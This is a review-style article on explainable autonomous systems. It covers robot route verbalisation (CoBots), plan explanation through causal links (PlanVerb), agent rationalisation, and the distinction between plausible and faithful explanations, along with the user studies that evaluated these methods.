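# Agent rationalisation and verbalised robot plans as explanations of autonomous systems

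## What it means for a robot or agent to explain itself

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or software agent that chooses its own actions over time without step-by-step human commands. Some also produce sentences about their behaviour. For example, a delivery robot may describe the route it took, planning software may give the reason for a step, and a game-playing agent may comment on each move. Computer scientists have built such programs since the early 1970s. Current work in robotics, automated planning and machine learning goes by several names, including explainable planning, verbalisation (turning a robot's plan or recorded experience into natural language) and rationalisation (giving the reason a person might have given). When a system "explains itself", a program reads a route, plan, log or other record and generates text from it. That record largely determines whether the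 text can reflect the process that produced the behaviour, but not whether the text reaches the right person while the machine is still working.

### A late delivery

Carnegie Mellon University has run four wheeled service robots, the CoBots, in its office buildings, where they travelled more than 1,000 kilometres on their own. Veloso (2017), in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, describes a delivery in which CoBot-2 set out towards an office and shared its planned path with CoBot-4, which detected a blocked hallway along that path. The robots' shared scheduling software then computed a new route, and CoBot-2 took it. Suppose the detour makes the parcel late. Veloso's list of questions for such a robot includes "Why are you late?", and Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, also mention an office worker who wants to know this. The replies below are illustrations, but researchers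 have built systems for each type.

A list of the robot's moves would read, "I took the lift to the seventh floor, crossed the bridge and came along the 7400 corridor to your office." Anyone could check this against the robot's position record, but the office worker would still have to guess why the robot used the bridge.

The robot can use its plan to explain the purpose of a step, for example, "I crossed the bridge because it leads to your corridor, and I have to be in your corridor to hand over the parcel." But someone who knows a shorter way will still think the robot made a mistake.

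That person needs a correction: "You are assuming the main hallway is open. Something is blocking it, and the bridge is now the shortest way." To generate this reply, the software must compare its own description of the building with an estimate of the listener's and find where they differ. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the listener's error a "first-order false belief", a social science term meaning that another person is wrong about a fact.

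The robot could also explain itself as a colleague might, by saying, "The hallway looked busy, so I thought I'd save time by going round." This is a rationale, a reason given in the natural language a person would use. It doesn't have to describe how the software computed the action.

Explaining a robot's behaviour is difficult partly because "why" is ambiguous. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user sending a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, only for it to head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Asked why, the robot could answer "how come?" (your younger brother drank the cold one this morning) or "what for?" (so that you can have a cold one when you go out later). Both answers may be true. Which one helps depends on what the user already believes, so Sakai and Nagai conclude that the robot has to estimate the user's expectations before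 choosing. Reporting everything would give the user far more detail than a person can take in.

### Plans, policies and the people watching

Definitions from automated planning make these differences exact. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. For a CoBot, it would include the robot's position and floor, what is in its basket, and which hallways it knows to be impassable. An action is something the system can do that changes the state, such as driving down a corridor or, since CoBots have no arms, asking a bystander to press the lift button. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) relate states and actions through a transition function, which takes an action and a state and returns the next state and a cost.

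A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩, computed in advance, that leads from the current state to a goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A policy is a rule or trained network that maps what the agent observes to what it does, written π(s) = a for every state s. An agent with a policy doesn't need to compute a sequence in advance, because the policy returns one action for any state the agent reaches.

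A plan contains its goal and its later steps, so a program can look up what an earlier step is for, but a trained policy has no comparable explicit record. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward (the Q value) of each action in each state. The agent's literal reason for acting is "the action had the highest Q value given this state", which is correct but almost useless to anyone who does not build such agents. Sakai and Nagai make the same complaint about learned policies in general, that the agent can only report that its action should maximise cumulative reward. According to the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), robots that learn by deep reinforcement learning still rely on models too complex for people to really understand how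 they reach a decision.

Describing a robot's actions in sentences means translating from numbers, even when the robot has an explicit plan. *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016) reports from an interview with Veloso that a CoBot computes distances to walls and assigns velocities to its motors. Somebody has to decide how much of this detail to include in an account of the trip. A developer may want battery levels, while a visitor may only want to know how long it takes to get from one office to another.

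The usefulness of an explanation also depends on who receives it. An operator supervises an autonomous system and can intervene. The office worker waiting for a parcel is not an operator, and can do little but wait after learning why the robot is late. An operator has to decide how to respond to a failure, and Ehsan and colleagues list some of the options, which are to try again, give the learning algorithm more training, or report a bug to the manufacturer. The stakes are higher where nobody can go and inspect the robot. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) deals with robots for sites such as nuclear facilities. It builds on principles that its authors wrote with staff of the UK's civilian nuclear regulator, under which autonomous components should be "demonstrably trustworthy" to operators.

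Both the office worker and the operator have a mental model of the robot, a working idea of what it does, how it works and what it will do next. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) separate functional understanding (what the robot does) from structural understanding (how it works). *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes that a mental model need not describe a system's internals so long as it captures the behaviour of interest, and that different users can hold different models of the same system. So an explanation could make a robot easier to predict while describing its workings incorrectly. That may be good enough for a commuter in the corridor, but it is a poor basis for repairing the robot.

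### Explanation, rationale and faithfulness

Ehsan and colleagues distinguish rationalisation from explanation, which they take to imply an accurate account of the underlying decision process. Rationalisation generates what a human would most likely have said if they had been in full control of the agent. It need not reflect the true decision process, but Ehsan and colleagues require it to give some insight into what the agent is doing. They tried it on an agent that plays the arcade game Frogger.

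Ehsan and colleagues defend agent rationalisation by comparing it to how people explain themselves. People often lack full conscious access to their own reasons and, when pressed, make up something plausible. Listeners still accept these accounts as a rough guide to what the speaker was thinking. Human-sounding reasons are also easy for non-experts to follow and quick to generate, which suits a person working alongside a machine in real time. Ehsan and colleagues concede that anyone who needs accuracy may have to supplement the rationale with another method.

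The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. A listener can fill the gaps in a colleague's improvised reason because people get busy, bored and impatient in similar ways. A route planner or a trained network does not, so what a listener guesses from its human-sounding reason may be wrong. Other researchers use a stricter definition of explainability. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed existing definitions and defined it as an agent's ability to provide information about its inner workings so that an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. A rationale learned only from human talk would probably not meet this definition.

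Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. The reply "The hallway looked busy, so I thought I'd save time by going round" is plausible but unfaithful, because in the episode Veloso describes, CoBot-4 detected the blockage and the scheduler changed the route. Believing the reply does the office worker no harm, but it would lead a technician to inspect the wrong robot's sensors.

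Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Ratings of how sensible or satisfying an explanation is therefore measure only its plausibility. Better user performance doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

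A convincing but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous when more depends on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with such an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because the listener wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded. That seems too strong for a robot carrying post, where a readable sentence is useful, but it is about right when an operator is deciding whether to abort a mission.

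Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. For example, "A hallway on my route was blocked, so I came another way" omits CoBot-4 and the scheduler, but it states the cause correctly and would be faithful enough for most purposes.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps plausibility and faithfulness as separate dimensions and adds a third, utility. An explanation has utility if it helps a person reach some goal, such as judging more accurately when to rely on the system. Sun studies language models, including their reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer), and warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the underlying decision process. The warning now applies to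 robots too, since some run on models that write out reasons before the robot moves.

### From expert systems to the 2018 grouping

The earliest systems had less trouble with faithfulness because their internal records were readable. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), presented at MIT, describes the program later known as SHRDLU, which controlled a simulated robot that stacked blocks and answered typed questions about what it had done. In one dialogue, a user asks why it picked up an object, and it answers "to get rid of it". Asked why it did that, it replies "to clean off the red cube". It found these answers in its tree of goals and subgoals, where the reason for a step is the goal above it.

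MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford that helped physicians identify infections, applied the same idea to diagnosis. It worked from several hundred if-then rules, and each question it asked came from one of them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, traces the explanations to a debugging aid. By 1973 a user could type RULE to see the current rule in English. Randall Davis then replaced this with two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a revised version of a 1977 paper, gives examples of both. When MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists three facts it has already established about the organism, and prints the rule that the missing fact would complete.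 The physician can use HOW to find out where an established fact came from. In one case the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question.

Scott and colleagues wrote that a program that explains itself need not imitate human reasoning. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the program was using. But MYCIN had no record of why a rule was medically sound, and it interpreted each question without reference to the earlier conversation. In the project's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

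A trained network has no such rules to print, so researchers looked for other ways to explain its behaviour, and the number of methods grew. By 2018, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues could sort the earlier work into explaining machine learning, explaining plans, and a third group that covered both verbalising robots and rationalising agents. They objected that people do not constantly comment on what they are doing, but during a live mission must be able to say what they are doing and why when asked. Their own system, MIRIAM, let operators of remote vehicles ask such questions in a chat window.

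The objection holds for a robot that talks constantly as it moves, but it is weaker against the CoBot work, which started from questions people might ask. In *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, Perera and Veloso (2018) had the robot use its own log files to answer users' questions about time and distance. Those logs also record the robot's current path and whether anything is blocking it, which is most of the information it needs to answer truthfully about being late.

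The bigger problem is that the grouping puts verbalisation and rationalisation together, although a route description is based on where the robot went or plans to go, and a rationale on what people said in similar situations. Answering questions on demand doesn't ensure that the reasons given are the robot's own either. MIRIAM's reasons came from an expert who watched recorded missions and talked through the vehicle's behaviour, so its answer to an operator could still give the expert's reason rather than the vehicle's.

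The difference is clearer when the methods are sorted by the input each one uses. In the table, "tied" means that a change in the decision process would change the wording of the explanation.

| Method | What it reads | Are the words tied to the decision process? |
|---|---|---|
| Route verbalisation (Rosenthal and colleagues) | The planned or travelled route, on a labelled map | Tied to the route, but not to the reasons for choosing it |
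| Reasons for plan steps (Chakraborti and colleagues) | The plan, and the conditions that each step needs and brings about | Tied to the plan and the model of the task, but not to the search that found the plan |
| Model reconciliation (Chakraborti and colleagues) | Differences between the system's model and the listener's | Tied to the system's model; relevant only if the estimate of the listener's model is right |
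| Rationalisation (Ehsan and colleagues) | A state-action pair | Tied to the situation and the action, but not to how the agent chose it |
| Answers from a mission log (Perera and Veloso; Chiyah Garcia and colleagues) | Recorded status and history | Tied for recorded facts; in MIRIAM an expert supplies the reasons |
| Reasoning traces (Sun) | The model's own text | Uncertain without a test |

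## Describing a robot's route in words

Route verbalisation needs only a labelled map and a route, so it is the easiest of these methods to inspect. Rosenthal and colleagues developed it for the CoBots in 2016, when people had to search a robot's log files to find out what it had done. Because developers and visitors want different amounts of detail, the method can describe the same trip in many ways, and the robot chooses a description based on the listener's preferences.

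### The map and the route

The map is a pair M = ⟨P, E⟩. P is a set of points p = (x, y, b, z), where x and y are coordinates on one floor, b is the building and z is the floor. E is a set of straight edges e = ⟨p₁, p₂, d, t⟩. Each edge joins two points and records the distance d between them and the time t the robot needs to cover it. The CoBots' map covers three buildings joined by bridges. Each floor has its own coordinate system, and lifts and bridges link the floors.

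People then label some of the points by hand, because the software cannot name a place from its coordinates alone. A label gives a room number or a type of place, such as an office, a kitchen or stairs. Separate lists record which points lie in which corridor or bridge.

A route consists of a starting point, a finishing point, the ordered waypoints between them, and the edges that connect them. The planner marks the waypoints where the robot turns. A very simple program could describe this route with sentences such as "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". This description would be correct, but most people in the building would find room numbers more useful.

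The same code describes routes the robot is about to take and routes it has finished, and Rosenthal and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. If the program reads the plan, a sentence such as "I went through the 3200 corridor" may not be faithful to what happened, because it only reports what the robot planned to do. In the case of the late delivery, a narration of CoBot-2's original plan would describe a trip that never happened. Selvaraj (2017) reports in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, a master's thesis from the same group, that the algorithm can also work from log files and live data. This solves the problem as long as the programmer gives it the right input.

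### Three settings

Rosenthal and colleagues call the range of possible descriptions the verbalisation space. Each point in it is a triple (a, l, s) of values for abstraction, locality and specificity.

Abstraction sets the vocabulary. Level 1 uses the map's raw coordinates, Level 2 uses angles, distances and times, Level 3 simplifies the angles to left and right turns, and Level 4 uses the names of rooms, corridors and bridges. Locality sets whether the description covers the whole route, a region such as one floor, or the area within a fixed distance of a landmark. Specificity sets the amount of detail. A general picture covers the chosen part of the route in one statement, a summary has one statement for each floor of each building, and a detailed narrative covers every edge. This table, adapted from Selvaraj, shows what the robot reports when the locality is the whole route.

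| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General picture | First and last point | Total distance and time | Total distance and time | First and last landmark |
| Summary, for each floor | First and last point | Distance and time | Distance and angles | First and last landmark |
| Detailed narrative | End points, and time for each edge | Angle of each turn, and distance and time for each edge | Direction of each turn, and distance for each edge | Every landmark on the way |

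Four levels of abstraction, three of locality and three of specificity make 36 settings, but some of them give the same result. A general picture contains the same information at Levels 2 and 3. On a trip that stays on one floor, a summary is identical to a general picture.

### From a route to sentences

The Variable Verbalization algorithm takes a route, a map and three settings. Rosenthal and colleagues demonstrate it on a trip from Office 3201, on the third floor of the university's Gates building, to Office 7416 on the seventh. A researcher might want a detailed narrative of the whole route at Level 4.

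The program first chooses a vocabulary, which at Level 4 is the list of named landmarks. It then names the points along the route, so the starting point becomes Office 3201 and the points leading to the lift become the 3200 corridor. Next it selects the part of the route that the locality setting specifies, in this case all of it. Finally, it divides the route into segments. A detailed narrative keeps every edge, but the program merges neighbouring edges with the same name, which leaves seven segments: Office 3201, the 3200 corridor, the lift, the seventh-floor bridge, the kitchen, the 7400 corridor and Office 7416.

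The program then puts each segment into a sentence template. Level 4 has five templates, covering rooms, lifts, corridors and bridges, starting points, and finishing points. The corridor template consists of "I", a random choice between "went through" and "took", and a gap for the name. The verb varies only to avoid repetition. The program then joins the sentences with "then". The narration begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues this way until the robot reaches Office 7416.

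Someone who walked with the robot may only want to know how far they went on the seventh floor. The settings for that are Level 2, the seventh-floor region and a general picture. The program labels the edges with distances, discards everything outside the seventh floor, treats the rest as a single segment and fills in one template to produce "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

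Neither version would help a visitor retrace the trip. Selvaraj notes that the robot turned right to reach the lift, left at the kitchen and right at the office. The detailed narrative omits these turns because turns belong to Levels 2 and 3.

Rosenthal and colleagues ran the algorithm at all 36 settings on 24 random routes, half of them on a single floor. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction. Summaries averaged 14 to 21 words and general pictures 10 to 18. In these shorter texts, naming landmarks took more words than giving distances and times. Narrowing the locality shortened the descriptions further. The settings clearly change the length and vocabulary, but the test involved no readers, so it can't show whether an office worker would understand the short version better.

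### Turning requests into settings

Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, trained a text classifier to convert ordinary requests into settings such as "Level 4, Global Environment", which office workers don't ask for by name. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine that the robot had just arrived at their office. Each person typed 24 requests in pairs, first for one kind of description and then, after seeing an example, for the opposite kind. The 2,400 requests had six possible labels, one for the high end and one for the low end of each setting.

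The best classifier chose the right label for 73.37% of the requests, whereas guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. But the survey may have made the task too easy. Although it avoided the researchers' technical terms, one question asked how people would get the robot to "thoroughly recount its path", and participants could reuse the word "thoroughly".

The classifier did worse with new users. Seven people, who had first learned what the settings meant, made 84 requests for a changed description, and it labelled 46 of them correctly (55%). Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues report a success rate of 64% because they also count eight requests that were labelled wrongly but still satisfied the user. Their figure also includes eight correctly labelled requests whose answers did not match what the user expected. Users rated 40 replies as matching their expectations, 12 as almost matching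 and 32 as not matching. Some of the confusion came from the participants. One who was supposed to ask for a shorter description instead said "Tell me about your whole path", and was happy with the longer one that followed.

Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues don't consider these errors a problem, since the user can ask again. That is reasonable for a curious passer-by, but less so for someone in a hurry. The errors are also fairly harmless, because a wrong label changes which facts the robot reports, but those facts are still true.

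Cropping a route can mislead people, though, even when the classifier works. In a sample dialogue, the robot describes a trip that began at office 7717. When the user then asks only about an open area along the way, the robot says it started from office 7407. The program had kept only the part of the route near the open area and filled in the usual template with that part's starting point. Anyone who heard only the second reply would be wrong about where the trip began.

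### Answers that users can check

Perera and Veloso extended the questions people could ask from a single route to the robot's whole working history. Their program translates each question into an operation on the logs, with filters that select the relevant records. For example, "What was the farthest you had to travel while delivering a book?" becomes a search for the largest distance among deliveries whose object was a book. The other operations find the smallest value, the average and the total.

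A trained model picks out the key words in a question, and the program looks up their meaning in a stored list. For example, "farthest" might stand for the largest value. If a phrase isn't in the list, the robot asks the user what it means and saves the answer. Perera and Veloso tested the system on 133 questions from 20 people, starting with an empty list. By the end, it could handle about five questions in seven without making a mistake or asking for help.

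A user cannot verify a bare answer such as "42 seconds", so Perera and Veloso propose checkable answers, which include enough information to test the result. For its shortest task, the robot gives the date and reports that it left office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. The user can subtract the times, and anyone who was in O711 that afternoon might remember the robot passing. For totals, the robot also gives the number of tasks, the longest and shortest times, and the average.

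One of the published examples fails this check. The robot reports 14 escort tasks with a total time of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50 seconds, but 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5. This may only be a typing error in the paper, but users can catch this kind of error by checking the robot's answers. Checking is less useful when the log itself is wrong, because all the figures come from it and would still agree with each other. The same reply gives four seconds as the shortest escort task. A user would probably want to know how an escort task could be that short, but none of the operations could provide an explanation.

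### Narrating work in a kitchen

In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to ARMAR-III, a humanoid robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Because a kitchen robot also moves objects, its log must record more than its position. A program running alongside the robot adds an entry when the planner starts a new step, the base receives a new target, a hand moves, or the fingers open or close.

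The log describes the robot's work at three levels. The top level contains tasks, such as preparing a salad. The middle level contains the planner's actions, written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation for actions, their preconditions and their effects. The lowest level contains individual movements and grasps from the sensor data. Zhu and colleagues replaced the locality setting with one that selects among these levels, and the user can also filter the log by time or object. A narration of planned actions is quite readable, as in "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand," while a sensor-level narration includes hand speeds to six decimal places.

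Sentences in the sensor-level narration can also come directly from the log and still be misleading. One example describes the robot's right hand moving from the centre of the table to a corner, "for a total of 44.345375 mm", but the coordinates that Zhu and colleagues list place those two landmarks about 80 centimetres apart. The program names each end of a movement after a nearby landmark, so a hand that crosses the midpoint between two landmarks can appear to have travelled the whole distance.

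Zhu and colleagues want people to be able to find out what happened when a task goes wrong. But they tested the system in a simulation, partly to avoid failures of movement and perception. On a real robot, some log entries could be false. The program records a grasp when the fingers close by more than a set amount, so it might record one even when the hand closes on nothing.

### Handwritten templates and missing reasons

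All these systems build their sentences by combining a template with a map label, a plan or a log entry, so a developer who finds a false statement can trace it to the record or rule that caused it.

Using the kitchen system somewhere else takes a lot of manual work, because people have to supply new maps of the landmarks and adjust the templates. Selvaraj considers labelling by hand impractical for large buildings, and trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor a CoBot had reached by lift. The network made no mistakes on the test images, but if it made one in use, the wrong floor would go straight into the narration.

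Later researchers kept much of this structure but changed how the text is produced. PlanVerb extended the verbalisation space to task plans, while other systems use language models to write the sentences. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) offers alert, info and debug modes, which resemble the specificity setting. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) find that narratives built from formal records are mostly truthful but wordy, and they use a language model to rewrite them. In *From Woofs to Words*, Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026) describe a robotic guide dog that still uses a planner to compute routes, and a language model to tell the user how long each will take and how many doors are on the way.

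Better wording doesn't explain why a robot took a route. None of the templates that Rosenthal and colleagues published contains the word "because". Selvaraj acknowledges that "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and that it becomes an explanation when the robot adds that this was the shortest path. In his thesis, the robot does give one kind of reason, which is that it believes it is near a certain room because it sees a chair there. That explains how the robot recognised the place, but not why it went there. To say that a route was the shortest, a program has to compare it with the alternatives, but the route plan contains only the chosen route.

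## Describing a task plan and the reasons for its steps

Unlike a route, which is a list of places, a task plan comes with a description of what each action needs and what it changes. A program can use that description to work out what a step is for, and so give the reasons that the route narrations lack. The idea is much older than these robots. Mellish (1989) considered plans a good subject for research on language generation because planning researchers broadly agree on what a plan contains, whatever it is about.

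### Preconditions, effects and causal links

Imagine a robot with an arm that has to take a parcel from the mail room to an office. In PDDL, a programmer could define the action of picking up a parcel like this:

```
(:action take
  :parameters (?r - robot ?p - parcel ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (parcel-at ?p ?l))
  :effect (and (holding ?r ?p) (not (parcel-at ?p ?l))))
```

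The names with question marks are variables, which the planner replaces with a particular robot, parcel and place. The preconditions require the robot and the parcel to be in the same place. After the action, the robot is holding the parcel, and the parcel is no longer lying there. With similar definitions for moving and putting something down, a planner could produce this plan.

| Step | Action | Needs | Brings about |
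|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go from the entrance to the mail room | Robot at the entrance | Robot in the mail room |
| 2 | Take the parcel | Robot and parcel in the mail room | Robot holding the parcel |
| 3 | Go from the mail room to the corridor | Robot in the mail room | Robot in the corridor |
| 4 | Go from the corridor to the office | Robot in the corridor | Robot in the office |
| 5 | Put the parcel down | Robot in the office, holding the parcel | Parcel in the office (the goal) |

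A causal link connects two steps if the earlier one brings about a fact that the later one needs, and no step in between undoes it. Some planners record these links as they search. If a planner doesn't, a program can recover them from the finished plan. Lindner and Olz describe a method for this in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*. For each precondition, the program searches backwards through the earlier steps and stops at the first one that brings about the required fact. For example, Step 5 requires the robot to be holding the parcel. The program passes over Steps 4 and 3, which only move the robot, and stops at Step 2. This link supports the sentence "I took the parcel so that I could put it down in the office." The same search links Step 1 to Steps 2 and 3, Step 3 to Step 4, Step 4 to Step 5, and Step 5 to the goal.

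*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) turns chains of causal links into logical proofs. In their system, a step is necessary if it achieves a goal or brings about something that another necessary step requires. Taking the parcel is necessary because the robot must be holding it to put it down, and putting it down achieves the goal. If the planner is sound, such a proof is always correct about the plan.

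Proofs are easy to find, but there can be far too many of them. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their program on a plan for assisting a user, which had 47 steps, counting both single actions and the larger tasks they belong to. With a limit of two seconds per step, the program found an average of 961 explanations per step, and 8,147 for one step. Some valid explanations are also silly. In a smartphone example, the program could say that the reason for sending a picture was to have it attached to an email. A practical system therefore needs rules for choosing which reasons to mention.

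### How PlanVerb builds a sentence

*PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that uses such rules to describe task plans. The program keeps the three settings of the verbalisation space for routes, adapts them to actions and objects, and adds a fourth for the amount of explanation.

PlanVerb gets its vocabulary from semantic tags, which are comments in the planning file. For each action, the person who writes the file gives a verb, a subject and the phrases that can follow. The example for moving offers "go / travel / move", and the program picks one at random. An exclamation mark after the destination phrase means the program must always include it, but it can drop the starting place to save words. Facts have tags too, so the program can put a goal into words. A software library conjugates the verbs so that PlanVerb can describe the same plan before, during or after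 the trip.

Tagging takes less work than writing whole sentence templates. Canal and colleagues used the same program for office robots, planetary rovers, and robots that help people eat and get dressed. Someone still has to tag every action, and a badly chosen verb would misdescribe a correct plan.

The program sorts causal links between steps into immediate and deferred justifications. If step *i* has a causal link to a later step *j*, then *j* is an immediate justification of *i* when every step between them also has a causal link to *j*. Otherwise, *j* is a deferred justification. In the parcel plan, taking the parcel is an immediate justification for going to the mail room. Putting the parcel down (Step 5) is a deferred justification for taking it, because Step 3 comes in between and has no direct link to Step 5. A goal explanation names the goal that a step achieves. The explanation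 setting determines which of these reasons the text includes.

| Level | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| E1 | The steps in order, without reasons |
| E2 | Immediate justifications |
| E3 | Also deferred justifications that lead to a step achieving a goal |
| E4 | Also the goals themselves |
| E5 | Also all other deferred justifications |

To summarise the parcel plan at level E4, the program traces the causal links backwards from Step 5, which achieves the goal, and writes a script with an entry for each step. Each entry lists the step, the earlier steps that immediately enable it, the later steps it helps to enable, and any goal it achieves. The entry for taking the parcel lists Step 1 as the step that enables it and Step 5 as the step it helps to enable.

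Because the user asked for a summary, the program also shortens the plan. Steps 3 and 4 are the same action, and step 4 begins where step 3 ends, so the program merges them into a single trip from the mail room to the office. It can also merge repeated actions on different objects, such as turning three grasps into one grasp of three objects.

It then drops the entries for steps that will appear in another step's sentence. Step 1 doesn't need its own sentence, for instance, because the sentence about taking the parcel mentions it. The program joins the remaining pieces with stock phrases such as "which will allow" and "so". The result would read roughly as follows:

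"I will go from the entrance to the mail room, which will allow me to take the parcel so I can later leave the parcel at the office. I will travel from the mail room to the office (via the corridor) so I can leave the parcel at the office to achieve the goal of the parcel being at the office."

The repetition is typical because PlanVerb doesn't use pronouns. At level E1 with full detail, it would describe the same plan in five short sentences, without giving reasons.

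### Testing the explanations on readers

Canal and colleagues gave 42 people two accounts of one plan, in which two robots did jobs around an office. One account (E1) listed every step without reasons, and the other (E4) summarised the plan and included justifications and goals. One group read E1 first and the other read E4 first. Most readers knew nothing about task planning. The participants answered multiple-choice questions about why certain steps were in the plan.

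With the justifications, more than 80% of readers answered correctly, rising to 97.62% on one question. With only the step list, about half answered correctly, and no more than 61.90% did on any question. Between 20% and 40% said they didn't know the answer when they had only the step list, compared with at most one of the 42 readers when they had the justifications. Readers' confidence in their answers averaged 5.67 out of 7 with the justifications and 4.11 without. They rated the grammar of the two texts almost equally.

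These differences are large, but they can't all be attributed to the justifications, because the two accounts also differed in summarisation. The step list included every intermediate movement and switched back and forth between the robots, while the summary separated the plan by robot and merged repeated steps. Testing a summary without reasons, or a full step list with them, would have shown how much each change contributed. The questions also favoured the justified account, because they asked for reasons, which that account contained. People could evidently find and understand a reason in machine-generated prose, but the results don't show whether they could have predicted the robots' next move or spotted a mistake in the plan.

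An earlier experiment did isolate the effect of the explanations, and showed no benefit. In *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), Bercher, Biundo and colleagues asked 59 people to connect a television, a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player and an amplifier using an electronic assistant's instructions. Thirty of them, chosen at random, also saw two explanations of the kind that causal links provide, for example that a step served to carry the video signal from the player to the television. This group rated their certainty that they had connected everything properly at 4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.66 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

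The scores were already so high that they could hardly have improved, and more confidence would not always have been better, because some participants were "certain" even though they had forgotten some of the cables. Bercher and colleagues measured how sure people felt, whereas the PlanVerb study measured how well people understood the plan. Still, a robot's designer should not assume that stating a reason makes people more confident in a plan.

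### When a causal link gives the wrong reason

PlanVerb also lets users ask about a single step. In a published example, someone asks why the robot went to the kitchen, and the robot lists four things it will then be able to do. The last is to "move from the kitchen to the desk". The robot does have to be in the kitchen before it can make that move, but leaving the kitchen is not the purpose of going there.

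Lindner and Olz show how explaining a plan through its causal links can give a step the wrong purpose. A causal link records only that one step makes another possible, but the words "so that" present the second step as the purpose of the first. In their example, a robot must serve a coke and also keep one in the fridge, which has room for only one. The robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Serving creates the empty space that refilling requires, so a causal link runs from serving to refilling. The usual wording would be that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge later. This reverses the actual reason, because the robot has to refill the fridge as a result of serving the coke.

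Sometimes a plan has no causal link between two steps that people would expect to be connected. Lindner and Olz programmed a robot to go from an office into a noisy lab while keeping the noise out of the office. It asks someone to open the door, drives through and asks someone to close the door. The robot can ask for the door to be closed at any time, so this request has no preconditions, and no causal link connects it with the opening of the door. But a person would explain the request by saying that the door is open because the robot had to get in.

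To find such reasons, Lindner and Olz use a counterfactual test. The program changes a fact that is true just before a step to false. If the robot could then skip the step and still reach the goal with some or none of the later steps, the fact made the step necessary. If the office had still been quiet after the robot entered the lab, the robot would not have needed anyone to close the door. The program therefore gives the explanation that opening the door ended the quiet, so it must be closed again. The test took 120 milliseconds for the three-step plan. Longer plans could take much more time because the test is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

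Causal links can also suggest an intention that the plan does not contain. If a robot serves a guest coffee and then water, either action achieves the goal of serving a drink. The backwards search stops at the water only because the water was served last. The explanation "I served water so that you would have a drink" would reflect how the search works rather than an intention in the plan.

All of these explanations depend on how a programmer defines the actions. In Lindner and Olz's printed definitions, driving into the lab requires the robot to be in the office but doesn't require the door to be open, which is probably a mistake. A planner using these definitions would send the robot straight at the closed door, and a program could find no causal link between opening the door and driving through it. Explanations from causal links accurately reflect the plan and the definitions, but those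 may be wrong about the building.

### Which steps to mention first

A complete account of a plan can take too long, even if all the reasons are good. An operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor may only want to know what job it is doing. Most programs describe the steps in order, and since almost every job starts with driving somewhere, the operator learns very little from the first sentence.

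Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose steps by how much they would tell the listener. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2022, and the authors posted it online again in November 2025.) Their program keeps an estimate of the listener's beliefs, in the form of the plans the listener considers possible and the probability of each. If *o* is a set of steps that the robot could mention, its information gain is

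IG(*o*) = log P(*o* | π_R) − log E[P(*o* | π)]

Here π_R is the robot's actual plan, and P(*o* | π) is the probability that the listener would hear *o* if the plan were π. E is the average over all the plans the listener considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The gain is high when the steps fit the actual plan much better than the alternatives.

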